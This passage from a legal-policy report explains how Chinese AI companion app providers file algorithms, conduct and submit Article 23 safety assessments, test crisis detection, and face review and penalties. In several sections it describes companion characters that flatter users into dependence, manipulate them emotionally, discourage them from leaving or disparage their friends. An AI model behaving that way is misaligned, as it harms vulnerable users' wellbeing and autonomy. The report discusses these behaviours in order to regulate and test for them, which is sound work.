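The company can save time by writing one basic file on its system, safeguards, data handling and complaints procedure, then adapting it for each filing. It needs three things from the supplier: the registration number, the algorithm filing number and a summary of how the supplier handled the training data. The company has to do the rest itself, including testing how the characters respond to a suicidal user or a user who tries to leave.

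It should also keep a list of the documents that name the model. If it changes supplier in the spring, it will probably have to update the algorithm filing within ten working days, correct the model's name and number on its product page, and ask the local office about its registration. It may also need a new assessment under Article 22 if the new model makes a major change to the service.

| Procedure | Does it apply? | Where it goes | What the company can reuse |
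|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing under the 2022 rules and Article 26 | Yes, on the more likely reading | The CAC's online system | The supplier's technical description; the self-assessment has to cover the app itself |
| Algorithm filing under the deep synthesis rules | Yes, if the app counts as a public-opinion service | The same system | The same entry should do for both |
| Assessment under the deep synthesis rules | Possibly, because of the synthetic voices | The company does it or hires an institution | The voice supplier's tests and consent records |
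| Full generative AI registration | No, the supplier has completed it | The CAC, through the provincial office | The supplier's registration number, which the app has to display |
| Local generative AI registration | Yes, in practice | The local cyberspace office | The supplier's registration and the basic file |
| Assessment under Article 22 | Yes, at launch | The Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office | The basic file and the supplier's data summary; the work on dependence, crises and users' ages is new |
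| Assessment under the 2018 rules | Probably not, while conversations stay private | The national online platform | Most of the description of safeguards |
| Ethics review | Perhaps an internal review; expert review is less likely | An ethics committee or service centre | The risk analysis from the Article 22 assessment |
| Draft rules on virtual humans | Probably not, with only still portraits | The draft adds no register | Consent records, if the company later adds animated figures |

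## Carrying out the assessment and writing the report

Article 23 of the final rules lists the subjects a provider's assessment should focus on, but sets no format, test method or pass mark. Two providers could cover every subject and still submit reports of very different value, depending on the evidence they collected.

### The required contents in both texts

The CAC's draft listed six items in Article 22. The final list has eight, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's translation. Latham & Watkins' English summary matches the translation on the first seven but omits the eighth, a general item for other matters.

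| Subject | Draft, Article 22 | Final rules, Article 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | No separate item | The state of the provider's safety safeguards |
| Training data | No separate item | How the provider handles training data |
| Users in danger | Recognition of high-risk tendencies, emergency measures, human takeover | Recognition of extreme situations, emergency measures, management of interventions |
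| Users and usage | Number, time spent, age structure, distribution by group | Number, time spent, age structure "etc." |
| Minors and older people | No separate item | Protective measures for minors, older people "etc." |
| Complaints | Complaints, reports and responses | The same, with reports from the public named |
| Known problems | Correction of major safety problems since the last assessment | The same, without the reference to the last assessment |
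| General compliance | How the provider carries out Articles 8 to 20 | No such item |
| Other | Other matters that need explaining | Other matters that need assessing |

Articles 8 to 20 of the draft contained nearly all of a provider's duties, including those on training data, minors and older people. The agencies replaced the broad item covering these articles with shorter items on named topics, which makes it harder for a provider to cover minors only in passing. But the two-hour reminder, the right to leave a conversation and the right to delete chats no longer have an obvious place in the report. They fit best under safeguards. Leaving them out would be risky, because Article 23 lists priorities and the duties still apply.

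Neither list mentions emotional manipulation. The draft banned it in Article 7, just before the range of articles that the sweeping item covered. The final rules ban it in Article 8, along with flattering users into dependence. Providers have to decide for themselves where in the report to cover it.

### Safeguards

The duties behind this item are mainly in Articles 9 and 10. A provider needs working procedures for matters such as content, data security and emergencies, and it must be able to warn of dependence and protect users' mental health. Dated records of staff using a procedure are much better evidence than the procedure itself, because a company can write a procedure quickly.

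The two-hour reminder in Article 18 is easy to test. Latham & Watkins list it among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the translation it applies to all users. The provider can keep test accounts open past two and four hours on each version of the app, and report the share of real sessions over two hours in which the reminder appeared. This is better evidence than a screenshot, which shows only that the reminder was designed. The provider should also explain what counts as a break, because if a five-minute pause resets the clock, someone can talk to a character all evening without seeing the reminder.

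To check the duty to let users leave, testers can ask to stop by button, voice and typing, then count how often the character keeps talking. For the ban on making dependence a goal of the service, the best evidence is probably the targets the company uses to judge its product team. If the team's bonuses depend on minutes per user, a sentence in the report about healthy use is not very convincing.

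### Training data

Article 11 requires a provider that trains or fine-tunes a model to obtain its training data lawfully, clean and label it, check the safety of synthetic data and inspect the collection regularly. A list of sources, with the licence or contract for each and the results of sample checks, would cover most of this. A developer that only calls another company's model has the supplier's summary as its main evidence, and saying that the supplier is responsible is a weak answer.

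Users' own conversations are harder to deal with. Under Article 16, a provider may not train a model on interaction data that is sensitive personal information unless the user gives separate consent or a higher law provides otherwise. The draft applied this rule to all interaction data. 段 and colleagues think the opt-out systems common in the industry may have to change. The narrower final wording is of limited help to providers, because a single message to a companion can mix sensitive information, such as a diagnosis or a debt, with ordinary conversation. The provider has to show how it separates the sensitive parts, or else obtain separate consent for everything it uses. It can then sample training records at random and trace each one to a consent. Accepting a general privacy policy at registration does not count as separate consent.

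### Users in danger

Article 13 requires a provider to recognise users in danger and respond, so the report needs evidence on both. To measure the response, testers can act out a conversation in which a user gradually reveals a plan for suicide, once in the afternoon and once at three in the morning. The provider records how soon it sends a calming reply, offers help and calls the contact person.

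The report should show that the phone numbers for guardians and emergency contacts work. It should give the share of users with a contact on file, the share of those numbers that the provider has confirmed, and how many of the provider's calls were answered. The rules no longer require a human to take over the conversation, but the phrase "management of interventions" suggests that the report should still explain who decides to make a call and who is on duty at night. An answer that gives only a hotline number and a claim to monitor users around the clock is weak.

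### Numbers of users and time spent

This item does not correspond to any single duty, but its figures help an official judge the rest of the report, for example whether the provider has enough moderators.

A useful report would show how time is distributed among users, including how many pass two, four and six hours a day, because an average can hide heavy use. If 950 of 1,000 users spend ten minutes a day with a companion and the other 50 spend five hours, the average is only 24.5 minutes, but those 50 account for about 61% of the total time. The report should also separate ages the provider has checked from ages users entered themselves. The agencies no longer ask for distribution by group, but a provider that knows its heaviest users are mostly teenagers has good reason to report it.

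### Minors and older people

To show that it keeps virtual partners and relatives from minors, a provider must first show that it can recognise minors. *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), a guideline from the Cybersecurity Association of China (中国网络空间安全协会), suggests several methods, including identity documents, questions about age and automated analysis. Asking for a birth date is easy, but a 15-year-old can enter a false one. The provider could test its method on volunteers whose ages it knows and report how often it mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors. The second error also matters, which is why Article 14 requires a way to appeal.

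Testers can then use accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. They should search the catalogue for romantic characters and try to get a homework helper to act as a girlfriend over fifty messages. A filter that removes every character labelled "girlfriend" would pass the catalogue search but might not stop the homework helper from taking on that role. Terms of service that limit the app to adults are even weaker evidence. For children under 14, the provider also needs records of a guardian's consent, and it should test whether guardians can block a character and receive alerts.

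Article 15 requires that older users receive warnings and help. To assess this, a provider could ask a group of them after a session what the warning said, and report how long its staff took to answer requests for help. Larger type is welcome, but it doesn't show whether users understood the warning or got help promptly. The "etc." in the item also lets a provider report on other vulnerable people, such as users with a serious mental illness, whom 董 and 汪 consider poorly served by categories based on age.

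### Complaints and known problems

Article 21 requires an easy way to complain, a clear procedure and a time limit for replies. The report should break complaints down by subject and give the time taken and the outcome. A statement that all complaints were resolved on time is not very informative if staff closed them with a standard message. A very low number of complaints may mean that users are satisfied or that the complaint button is hard to find, so testers should file some complaints themselves.

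The item on known problems refers back to Article 24, which requires a provider to act on major safety risks and keep records. For each problem, the report should give the date, the cause, the correction and the result of a later test. The draft would also have required a provider to tell the authorities when it found that a user was in serious danger. Article 24 now concerns risks in the service and contains no duty to report them, so officials may first learn of a problem from the assessment. A provider with a million users would probably have some problems to report if it looked carefully.

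### How the generative AI standard turns assessment into tests

China already has a method for this kind of assessment, written for generative AI registration. Under TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (TC260-003, February 2024), the assessor marks each clause as met, not met or not applicable, with proof for each clause that is met and an explanation for each that is not. If the provider has taken some measures but still falls short, it describes them and gives a plan for the rest. This would suit a companion report well, because it gives a provider an acceptable way to admit that something isn't finished.

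The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which builds on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a translation of the full text. For each requirement, an appendix describes what to examine, what result to expect and how to judge it. The main numerical tests are as follows.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
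|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or audio | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
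| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The last test keeps a provider from passing by having its model refuse everything. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health, which a cautious model might refuse to discuss. The percentages are the same as in 2024. The new standard has only the 90% rate for answers in its main text. The other figures are in the appendix, which is "for reference".

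Some non-numerical checks that go beyond reading a policy would also transfer well. The assessor interviews monitoring staff to see whether they understand their work, compares complaint records with the provider's own deadlines, and switches off the use of chats for training to see whether it really stops.

However, the overall pass rate can hide a serious weakness. The question bank needs only 20 questions on endangering someone's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that answered all ten dangerously and everything else well would still score 99%.

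### Dependence, manipulation and long conversations

The standard's 31 risks don't include dependence or emotional manipulation, and the closest is the one on physical and mental health. The standard also measures safety by counting acceptable answers to test questions and doesn't require anyone to test a long conversation, so it can miss the slow manipulation 陈姿含 warned of, in which each message is lawful on its own.

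Refusal rates are also a poor measure of how well a model handles a crisis. A model that declines to discuss suicide produces no forbidden content, but Article 13 calls for comfort and encouragement to seek help. A user who has just disclosed a suicide plan may also react very badly to a refusal.

SESEC expected national standards to supply the missing thresholds once the draft became final. As of early December 2026, TC260 does not appear to have published one for human-like services. In January it circulated a general guide to AI application security, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), for comment. In June it released a draft on AI applications involving minors, with comments due by 16 August, according to USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026). The Cybersecurity Association's guideline is more relevant. It lists emotional attachment among the risks to minors and advises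 providers to limit companion functions appropriately, but it gives no way to measure attachment.

董 and 汪 cite an experimental study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that flattering AI replies reduced people's willingness to repair relationships and encouraged dependence. A provider could adapt that approach by making the character less flattering for a random half of consenting users. After two months, it would ask both groups about loneliness, friendships and how hard they find it to stop using the service. Random assignment would let the provider tell whether the reduced flattery caused any differences between the groups.

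Companies can also try to measure dependence directly. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025) lists emotional reliance on AI, along with self-harm, psychosis and mania, among the areas in which OpenAI evaluated its model. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), OpenAI found heightened attachment in a share of users similar to the share who showed signs of suicidal planning. A provider can therefore estimate how many users are attached, but the estimate depends heavily on where it draws the line between fondness and dependence. A companion app would need to draw that line with particular care, because people install it in order to form an attachment.

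To check for manipulation, testers could run scripted conversations over several hundred messages and count how often a character discourages the user from leaving, speaks badly of the user's friends or asks for money. There is no official pass rate for any of this, but if a provider published its method and repeated the tests after each update, officials could at least see whether the service was getting better or worse.

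### A worked example: detecting suicidal users

Suppose a companion app has 100,000 users active in a week and 0.15% of them, or 150 people, show signs of planning suicide. The provider's detector finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

It finds 135 people and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people. About one in eight of its roughly 1,134 alerts is therefore correct.

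The assumed 0.15% matches the figure OpenAI released in October 2025. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gives it as the share of weekly active users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning, or about 1.2 million of 800 million users. ChatGPT is a general assistant used around the world, so a Chinese companion app may attract more or fewer people in distress. OpenAI also described such conversations as very rare and hard to measure, according to TechBriefly. The figure is good enough for an example, but a provider should replace it with its own estimate.

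The results change a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 15 | 999 | 12% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.1% | 135 | 15 | 100 | 57% |
| 0.5% of users show signs | 450 | 50 | 995 | 31% |
| The detector finds 99% but wrongly flags 5% | 148 | 2 | 4,993 | 3% |

Whether one correct alert in eight is acceptable depends on what the provider does next. Sending a gentle message with a helpline number to 1,134 people does little harm, and most of those who didn't need it will ignore it. If the provider instead phoned 1,134 emergency contacts, it would wrongly tell about 999 of them that someone close to them might be suicidal. Article 13 reserves such calls for clear danger, so the provider needs a further check, probably by a person. At ten minutes per alert, that takes 27 hours of staff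 time a day. The reviewers will also wrongly dismiss some real cases, and the report should count these among the misses.

Saying "Our detector is 99% accurate" would be true in this example but useless, because a detector that never flagged anybody would be 99.85% accurate.

The report should give the number of alerts, the share that were correct and an estimate of the share of users in danger whom the detector missed. It should define what counts as a sign of suicidal planning and say whether the figures count messages, conversations or people. It should also give results for minors, older users, voice chats and dialects, since a detector trained on standard written Chinese may do badly on a teenager's slang. Officials also need to know which version the provider tested and what happened after the alerts, including how many calls reached nobody.

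The missed cases are the hardest to estimate. In the example, only about one in 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case, so staff who read the chats of 1,000 unflagged users would most likely find none. Finding none would be very weak evidence that the detector misses nobody. A better method is to have clinicians write several hundred realistic conversations, including indirect ones, and count how many the detector catches. The report should acknowledge that invented conversations may be easier to detect than real ones.

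A provider that reports a relative improvement also needs to give the starting rate, because officials otherwise cannot tell how many bad responses remain. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI announced a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. That reduction would leave 20 to 35 bad responses per 1,000 if there had been 100 before, but only two to four if there had been 10.

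### Recognising distress without spying on users

To find the 150 people in the example, the provider has to scan the conversations of all 100,000. 董 and 汪 note that a person's mental state is normally sensitive personal information. A leaked list of the 1,134 people flagged as suicidal would be harmful even though most of them were flagged wrongly.

The agencies reduced this conflict slightly. Article 11 of the draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. Article 13 of the final rules instead requires them to recognise safety risks that users face, while protecting users' privacy and personal information. Providers therefore have a better argument for looking only for danger, rather than keeping a daily record of every user's mood. But Article 18 still requires a special reminder for users who show signs of excessive dependence, and those signs are hard to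 notice without tracking a person's behaviour over time.

The Personal Information Protection Law permits some processing without consent, including when it is necessary to fulfil a legal duty or to protect life, health or property in an emergency. The emergency ground fits a call to a suicidal user's sister, but it is a much weaker basis for constantly scanning people who are well. A provider would probably rely on its legal duty under Article 13 for that scanning. Neither ground would justify using the results to sell anything.

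A provider can limit the intrusion by running the detector automatically, showing staff only the passages around an alert, deleting false alarms soon after review and keeping the results away from its advertising and pricing teams. But if it deletes the text of every false alarm, it can't later study why the detector went wrong, and the assessment will have less evidence to use. Article 16 also lets users delete their chats. Keeping a brief record of the alert and the outcome, without the conversation, seems a reasonable compromise. The provider should state in the report who can read flagged chats, for how long, and how many times staff opened them.

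Contacting a guardian raises a different problem, because the guardian may be causing the distress. A 14-year-old who tells a character about being beaten at home, and then about wanting to die, could be in more danger after a call to the parents. Article 13 makes no exception for such cases. A careful provider would ask for a second contact at registration, train its reviewers to look for signs of abuse, and describe in the report what reviewers do when they find them.

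### The weakness of self-assessment

The provider chooses the test questions and the sample, decides what counts as dangerous, and then evaluates the results itself. The Cybersecurity Association's guideline makes setting the assessment criteria one of the provider's steps. Even an honest company can do this badly, because people who built a safeguard tend to test it in the situations they had in mind when they built it.

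According to 董 and 汪, companies sell emotional responsiveness and adjust their algorithms to agree with users and keep them talking longer. The product team may therefore see an extra hour per user as success, even though the safety team sees it as a possible sign of dependence. Providers that are better at finding harm also report worse figures. One that finds 135 suicidal users in a week appears more dangerous than a competitor that reports none. Unless officials are suspicious of reports of zero cases, they will reward providers that are worse at detecting harm.

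Under TC260-003, three people sign a self-assessment: the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. Their signatures make it harder for managers to claim later that they knew nothing. The signatures add less in a small company, because a legal representative who also heads cybersecurity or legal affairs may sign for those roles too, with an explanatory note. Article 23 doesn't require any signatures, though a provider could sensibly adopt the practice.

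TC260-003 also allows a provider to hire an outside assessor. The assessor didn't build the product, but the provider still pays for the assessment and may prefer a firm known for easy passes. A shared set of test conversations would probably help more, if TC260 or another body kept it secret and changed it regularly. Every companion would then be tested with the same simulated users, such as a suicidal teenager and a lonely widower, and officials could compare the results. Until such a set exists, a provider can make its own report more credible by having outside clinicians write the crisis tests and by including any tests the product failed.

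## Submitting the report and going through review

Once the report is finished, the provider sends it to a provincial cyberspace office. Neither the draft nor the final rules require the provider to wait for an answer.

### Where the report goes

Under Article 22, a provider submits its report to the office of the province where it is located, wherever its users live. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing rank as provinces, so a Shanghai developer reports to the Shanghai office, while a Shenzhen developer reports to the Guangdong office. The article doesn't specify where a company should report if it is registered in Hainan but all its engineers and moderators work in Beijing. The registered address seems the safer choice, but the company should ask both offices, because an inspection would make sense only where the staff are.

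Neither text specifies a website, form or file format for submitting the report. Some of the same companies may also owe a separate data security report, for which the CAC has given more precise instructions. A company that handles "important data" must send that report within 20 working days of finishing its yearly assessment, as the CAC explained in 第一财经's *国家网信办就如何申请网络数据安全风险评估服务认证等答记者问* (2026). The report goes to the department that supervises the company, or to the provincial or national cyberspace office if no department is clearly responsible. The CAC also named bodies that can certify outside assessors for this work. The 20-day deadline does not apply to reports under the rules on human-like services, which have no equivalent deadline or certification.

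Until its office gives other instructions, a provider should send the report by a method that records the date, and ask for a written acknowledgement. The rules don't entitle the provider to one, but an app store may ask for proof that the report exists.

The final rules add one step to the draft's procedure. In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, the provincial office shares information from the report with the relevant departments "in accordance with procedures". Article 22 does not name those departments, but they are presumably the local counterparts of the agencies in Article 4. It is also unclear whether they get the whole report or a summary.

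Sharing could help, for instance if the police learn about a fraud risk before anyone loses money. But it also makes it riskier for a provider to be candid. A company that tells the cyberspace office its detector misses one suicidal user in ten may also be telling the police and the MIIT, both of which can summon its head or impose penalties. Neither text protects a provider that reports its own faults. Even with sharing, a provider must still send other departments any reports it owes them under other rules.

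### What provincial offices have published

By early December 2026, no provincial office appeared to have published a form, template or instructions for this report. The guidance available in Beijing and Guangzhou covers algorithm filing and generative AI registration.

The public statements from Shanghai and Zhejiang are about particular apps. 冯奕然's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), an article in the newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily), reports that the Shanghai office announced on 26 June that it would strengthen its guidance of local human-like services. In Zhejiang, the cyberspace office of Hangzhou's Yuhang district told the newspaper in May that it had pushed for the companion app EchoMe to be taken down and fixed. Both offices were responding to the newspaper's tests of companion apps, and neither explained what a report should contain.

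Two tenders help show how Shanghai officials handle this kind of paperwork. The Shanghai cyberspace office's tender for safety assessments requires a team of at least ten, at least six rounds of monitoring of services already online, and at least twelve person-months of on-site work. The contractor must also answer telephone questions about generative AI registration and help applicants fill in the forms. *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025), a tender from the city's Xuhui district, sets aside up to 1.25 million yuan for training local AI companies, coaching them through registration and regularly testing the safety of their algorithms. The district says it wants every company that should file to do so.

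Neither tender mentions human-like services, so both are weak evidence of what Shanghai will do with the new reports. They suggest that contractors may do much of the technical reading and that a provider can get help by telephone. A provider would be sensible to ask whether the office wants a paper or electronic report, who must sign it, whether one report can cover two similar apps, and whether the office confirms receipt.

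### The yearly review

| Step | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | To the provincial cyberspace office | The same, and the office shares information with other departments |
| Written review, every year | Assessment reports and audits | Assessment reports "etc." |
| Checking of facts | Required | Required |
| Assessment not done as the rules require | The office must order a new one by a deadline | The same |
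| Visit to the provider | The office must inspect and audit on site if it thinks this necessary | The office may inspect on site if it thinks this necessary |
| Algorithm filings | Yearly re-examination | Yearly check |
| Sandbox | Promoted by the CAC | Promoted by the CAC with other departments |

Article 27 requires the provincial office to review the reports on paper every year, but doesn't specify a month. If an office does this each November, an app that launches on 1 December 2026 will wait eleven months for its first review. If the app adds voice cloning in April and reaches 100,000 monthly users in July, the official will have three reports to read, the first of which describes the app before either change.

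The review is annual, but a provider only has to assess its service and submit a report when certain events occur. If the service has stopped changing and no new event occurs, the provider doesn't have to submit a new one. In November 2028, the official might be rereading a report from July 2027. The office can demand a new assessment by notice, and probably should if the old one no longer describes the service.

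The office must also check facts, though the article does not explain how. This check matters most, because a report can accurately describe a safeguard that does very little. After the rules took effect, 冯 found that the companion app 喵呜小手机 had added real-name and identity checks, but its ready-made characters still included many sexualised images, and some characters were 16-year-old girls. Such an app could truthfully report that it verifies its users. An official who opened an account and searched the catalogue would find the problem in minutes, which is a good reason to test at least a sample of apps every year.

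董 and 汪 want supervision of these services to move from formal compliance towards a real fit with the risks. If the offices reviewed only documents, they would mostly be checking formal compliance. How far reviews under Article 27 go beyond that depends on how much time the offices spend checking facts, and none appears to have published a plan.

### Orders to reassess and inspections

If a provider has not carried out the assessment as the rules require, the office must order it to redo the assessment by a set date. That wording would cover a report that left out minors or training data, so it is a little broader than Latham & Watkins' summary, which describes a provider that failed to conduct an assessment. Article 27 does not require the service to close in the meantime.

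A thorough report can reveal a dangerous service. If a provider tested its characters carefully and found that they often discourage users from seeing friends, the assessment would not need to be redone. The office would have to address the danger through its other powers, such as summoning the head of the company, because an order to reassess only corrects flaws in the assessment and its report.

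The agencies weakened the provision on site visits. Under the CAC's draft, an office had to carry out an on-site inspection and audit if it thought them necessary. Under the final rules it "may" inspect, and the article no longer mentions audits. During an inspection, officials might watch a test account pass the two-hour mark or ask the night staff what they do with an alert. An audit examines records more systematically, for example by tracing several hundred training conversations back to the users' consent. It takes longer but is better at finding faults that a demonstration wouldn't show.

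Other provisions partly make up for this loss. The Personal Information Protection Law already lets regulators inspect companies on site and require an outside audit when data handling carries considerable risk or an incident has occurred. But that law covers personal information, so it is a poor basis for auditing whether a character manipulates people. Article 17 still requires providers to audit how they handle minors' data. The provincial office no longer has an express duty to read those audits each year, though the "etc." in Article 27 may include them.

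The final text may also limit which providers an office can visit. In the draft, the power to visit had its own sentence, so an office could use it on any provider. The translation of the final text joins it to the sentence about providers that have not assessed properly, so a company could argue that only those providers face a visit. That argument would need to be checked against the punctuation of the Chinese original. It probably wouldn't help the company much, because Article 29 separately requires providers to cooperate with lawful inspections.

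### The separate check of algorithm filings

Cyberspace authorities also check algorithm filings every year under Article 26, in a separate process that uses different documents. The official looks at the entry in the CAC's register, including the type of algorithm and the self-assessment filed with it. The most likely fault is that the entry is out of date. The CAC's draft called the annual check a re-examination (复审), whereas the translation of the final text uses a word closer to "check". The agencies may have wanted something lighter, though neither version specifies what the official must do or what happens if the filing is wrong.

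A provider should compare its algorithm filing with its security assessment before either review. If the filing names last year's model and the assessment describes this year's, an official who sees both will reasonably wonder which model the company tested.

### Notice or permit

On the text alone, a provider that "submits" the report is giving notice rather than applying for anything. The text does not call for the provincial office to issue a decision, and it sets no time limit for one and no standard for refusal.

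Chinese licensing law supports this reading. The Administrative Licensing Law defines a licence as permission to carry on a particular activity, which an authority grants after examining an application. The law also bars departmental rules from creating new licences, so the five agencies could not, on their own authority, have made companion apps wait for approval.

The argument that the report is in effect a permit rests on practice. The CAC set a precedent when it built generative AI registration on an article that never mentions registration. Provincial offices could turn the new report into something similar by asking for corrections before they acknowledge receiving it. App stores add to the pressure because they must refuse an app that lacks its assessment. A cautious store may also demand more than the rules require. In the notice about ChatGPT-related apps that 解 and 赵 quote, the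 store operator told developers they needed a permit from the MIIT, although the deep synthesis rules it cited deal with assessments and filings.

Some lawyers, including Zhang Li in an interview with 法治日报, also say that a company should finish the necessary ethics review, filings and assessments before launching its product. That advice is about timing, however, and a company can finish an assessment without anyone approving it.

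The two sides are partly describing different products. A companion service offered on a website doesn't go through an app store, so its report works as a notice. An app needs the assessment to enter a store, but the provider can meet that condition without waiting for an official to act. Generative AI registration is harder because an official has to act before the name appears on the list. The assessment would in effect become a permit if app stores began to require proof from the provincial office. The rules don't provide for such proof, and there is no public sign so far that offices issue it.

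An unofficial licensing requirement would in some ways be worse for providers than an official one. The authority normally has 20 working days to decide on an official licence, and the applicant can challenge a refusal. If an app store requires an acknowledgement that the office never sends, the developer has no decision to challenge and may lose months.

There is still a reasonable argument for approval in advance. A character that encourages self-harm can harm a user in the first week, and a review eleven months later will not help that user. But officials would need the time and skill to judge each product, and approval after a weak review might reassure parents more than it should. The present system leaves responsibility with the provider. Whether that protects users depends mainly on how quickly officials read reports from the services that could do the most harm, and the rules set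 no order of priority.

### The AI sandbox

Under Article 28, the CAC is to work with other departments to guide and promote the construction of an "AI sandbox safety service platform". The agencies encourage providers to connect to it for technical innovation and safety tests. In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment for testing software without affecting real users or systems. Financial regulators also use the word for a scheme in which a company tries out a product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The platform in Article 28 sounds closer to a testing facility.

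Joining the platform is voluntary. A provider could use test tools it can't afford, find faults before launch and collect more convincing evidence for its report. The platform would also be a good place to keep a shared set of test conversations. These uses are guesses about what a sensible design would include, because Article 28 doesn't guarantee any particular service.

Providers that test in the sandbox are not promised any exemption. They still have to assess their service, send the report and file their algorithm. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act. China's rules give no such assurance and do not restrict what officials may do with faults they learn about through the platform. A small developer might reasonably wait to see the sandbox's terms before joining.

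The platform does not appear to be running yet. On the day the rules took effect, the standards official Fan Kefeng said that encouraging providers to use it was among the next steps, according to 郭.

### What the public cannot see

Neither text requires anyone to publish an assessment report, the result of a review or an order to reassess. The provincial offices don't have to announce how many reports they receive. Parents have no official list they can check to see whether a provider has assessed its companion app's risks.

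Generative AI registration is more open, at least in publishing the names of services. On 30 June 2026, the Shanghai office announced 13 newly registered services, bringing the total to 196, according to 界面's *上海市新增13款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The office could publish a similar list of companion services that have submitted a report, which would take little effort and reveal no secrets. Its contractors are unlikely to release this information themselves, because the Shanghai tender requires them to sign a confidentiality agreement and makes them liable for leaked results.

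Some secrecy is justified. A full report may describe which phrases the suicide detector misses, how a teenager could get past the age check, and what happened to individual users. Companies would also write less frankly if competitors and journalists could read everything. These reasons don't apply to a short summary of the date, the version tested, the main results and any unresolved faults, which providers can already publish. The public can also request documents under China's open government information rules, but an office can usually withhold trade secrets, private information and enforcement files.

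Under Article 5, industry bodies should guide providers to accept supervision by society. People outside the government can do little supervising without access to the reports, so they have to test the apps themselves. 冯 and other reporters at the newspaper did so in April and May 2026 and found that users could skip the minors' mode on some companion apps with one tap. Zhumengdao later made adult users verify their identity. EchoMe promised a similar check in its next version but had not returned to the app stores by 21 July.

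## What happens when a provider does not comply

The final rules allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan for providers that break them, and a provider may also have to stop offering the service. The CAC's draft contained no fines.

### The sanctions in order of severity

| Sanction | When it applies | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to correct by a deadline | A breach that no statute or State Council regulation penalises | Yes | Yes |
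| Regulatory interview | A considerable safety risk, or an incident | Yes | Yes |
| Warning or public criticism | Together with the order to correct | Yes | Yes |
| Suspension of new accounts or other related services | Together with the order to correct | No | Optional |
| Loss of the service | The provider refuses to correct the breach, or the breach is serious | Order to suspend it | Order to stop it |
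| Fine | The same | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, optional |
| Higher fine | The breach endangers life or health and has harmful consequences | None | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan |

In a regulatory interview (约谈), officials summon the company's legal representative or another person in charge and demand corrections. Chinese law doesn't treat these interviews or orders to correct as formal penalties. It does treat warnings as penalties, along with public criticism, in which the authority names the company in a notice.

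The CAC's draft let cyberspace offices at provincial level or above, and other relevant departments, summon providers for interviews. The agencies have since dropped the minimum level, so a city or district office may now be able to summon a provider if its general powers allow it.

The final rules add the power to suspend new accounts. This lets existing users keep their companions while the company fixes a fault, which is useful when a sudden closure might itself upset people.

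In シティユーワ法律事務所's translation, regulators must order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious, and they may add the lower fine. If someone's life or health has suffered, they must also impose the higher fine. Latham & Watkins write that regulators "may" order the provider to stop, which suggests they have more freedom to fine a company and let the service continue. The order covers only the "relevant services", so a company with a general chatbot could lose its companion function and keep the rest.

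A provider might challenge the order to stop. The Administrative Penalty Law lets a departmental rule create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, and it classes an order to close a business as a heavier penalty. Regulators could answer that the order corrects a danger and is not a punishment, or that a statute already gives them the power to issue it. The provider has a reasonable argument, but few companies that depend on the CAC for other filings are likely to test it in court.

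### Heavier penalties under other laws

Under Article 30, other laws apply first. Latham & Watkins gives the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as examples.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, matters most for content. Regulators can fine a company 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for failing to remove material that the law forbids. The fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the company refuses to correct the failure or the case is serious, and to between 2 million and 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious. In serious cases, regulators can also close the app, revoke the business licence and fine the managers responsible. An AI companion that keeps producing pornography could therefore cost its provider far more than Article 30 suggests.

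The Personal Information Protection Law allows the highest fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. It would apply to a provider that trained its model on users' medical disclosures without their consent.

Neither statute has an obvious penalty for failing to submit an assessment under Article 22, so the smaller fines probably apply. A provider that skips the assessment risks a fine of 100,000 yuan in most cases, while an honest assessment may reveal a data breach that costs millions. A company that thought only about fines might therefore skip the assessment, though it would still have to pass the app stores' checks.

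### Why losing the service can cost more than the fine

Suppose a companion app has 10,000 subscribers who each pay 30 yuan a month. Its revenue is 300,000 yuan a month, so the highest fine in Article 30 equals about 20 days' revenue. An order to stop the service would cost the company more than that in the first month, and Article 30 doesn't specify when or how the company may resume the service.

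Even a ban on new accounts can cost a company more than the ordinary maximum fine. If 10% of subscribers normally leave each month and nobody can replace them, monthly revenue falls from 300,000 yuan to 270,000, then 243,000, then about 219,000, a total loss of about 168,000 yuan over three months. A large platform, by contrast, may earn nothing from a companion function and can drop it without losing its main product.

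A provider can lose its service without any formal penalty. For example, a district office pushed for EchoMe's removal from the app stores, and the app was still missing in July.

### What app stores have to do

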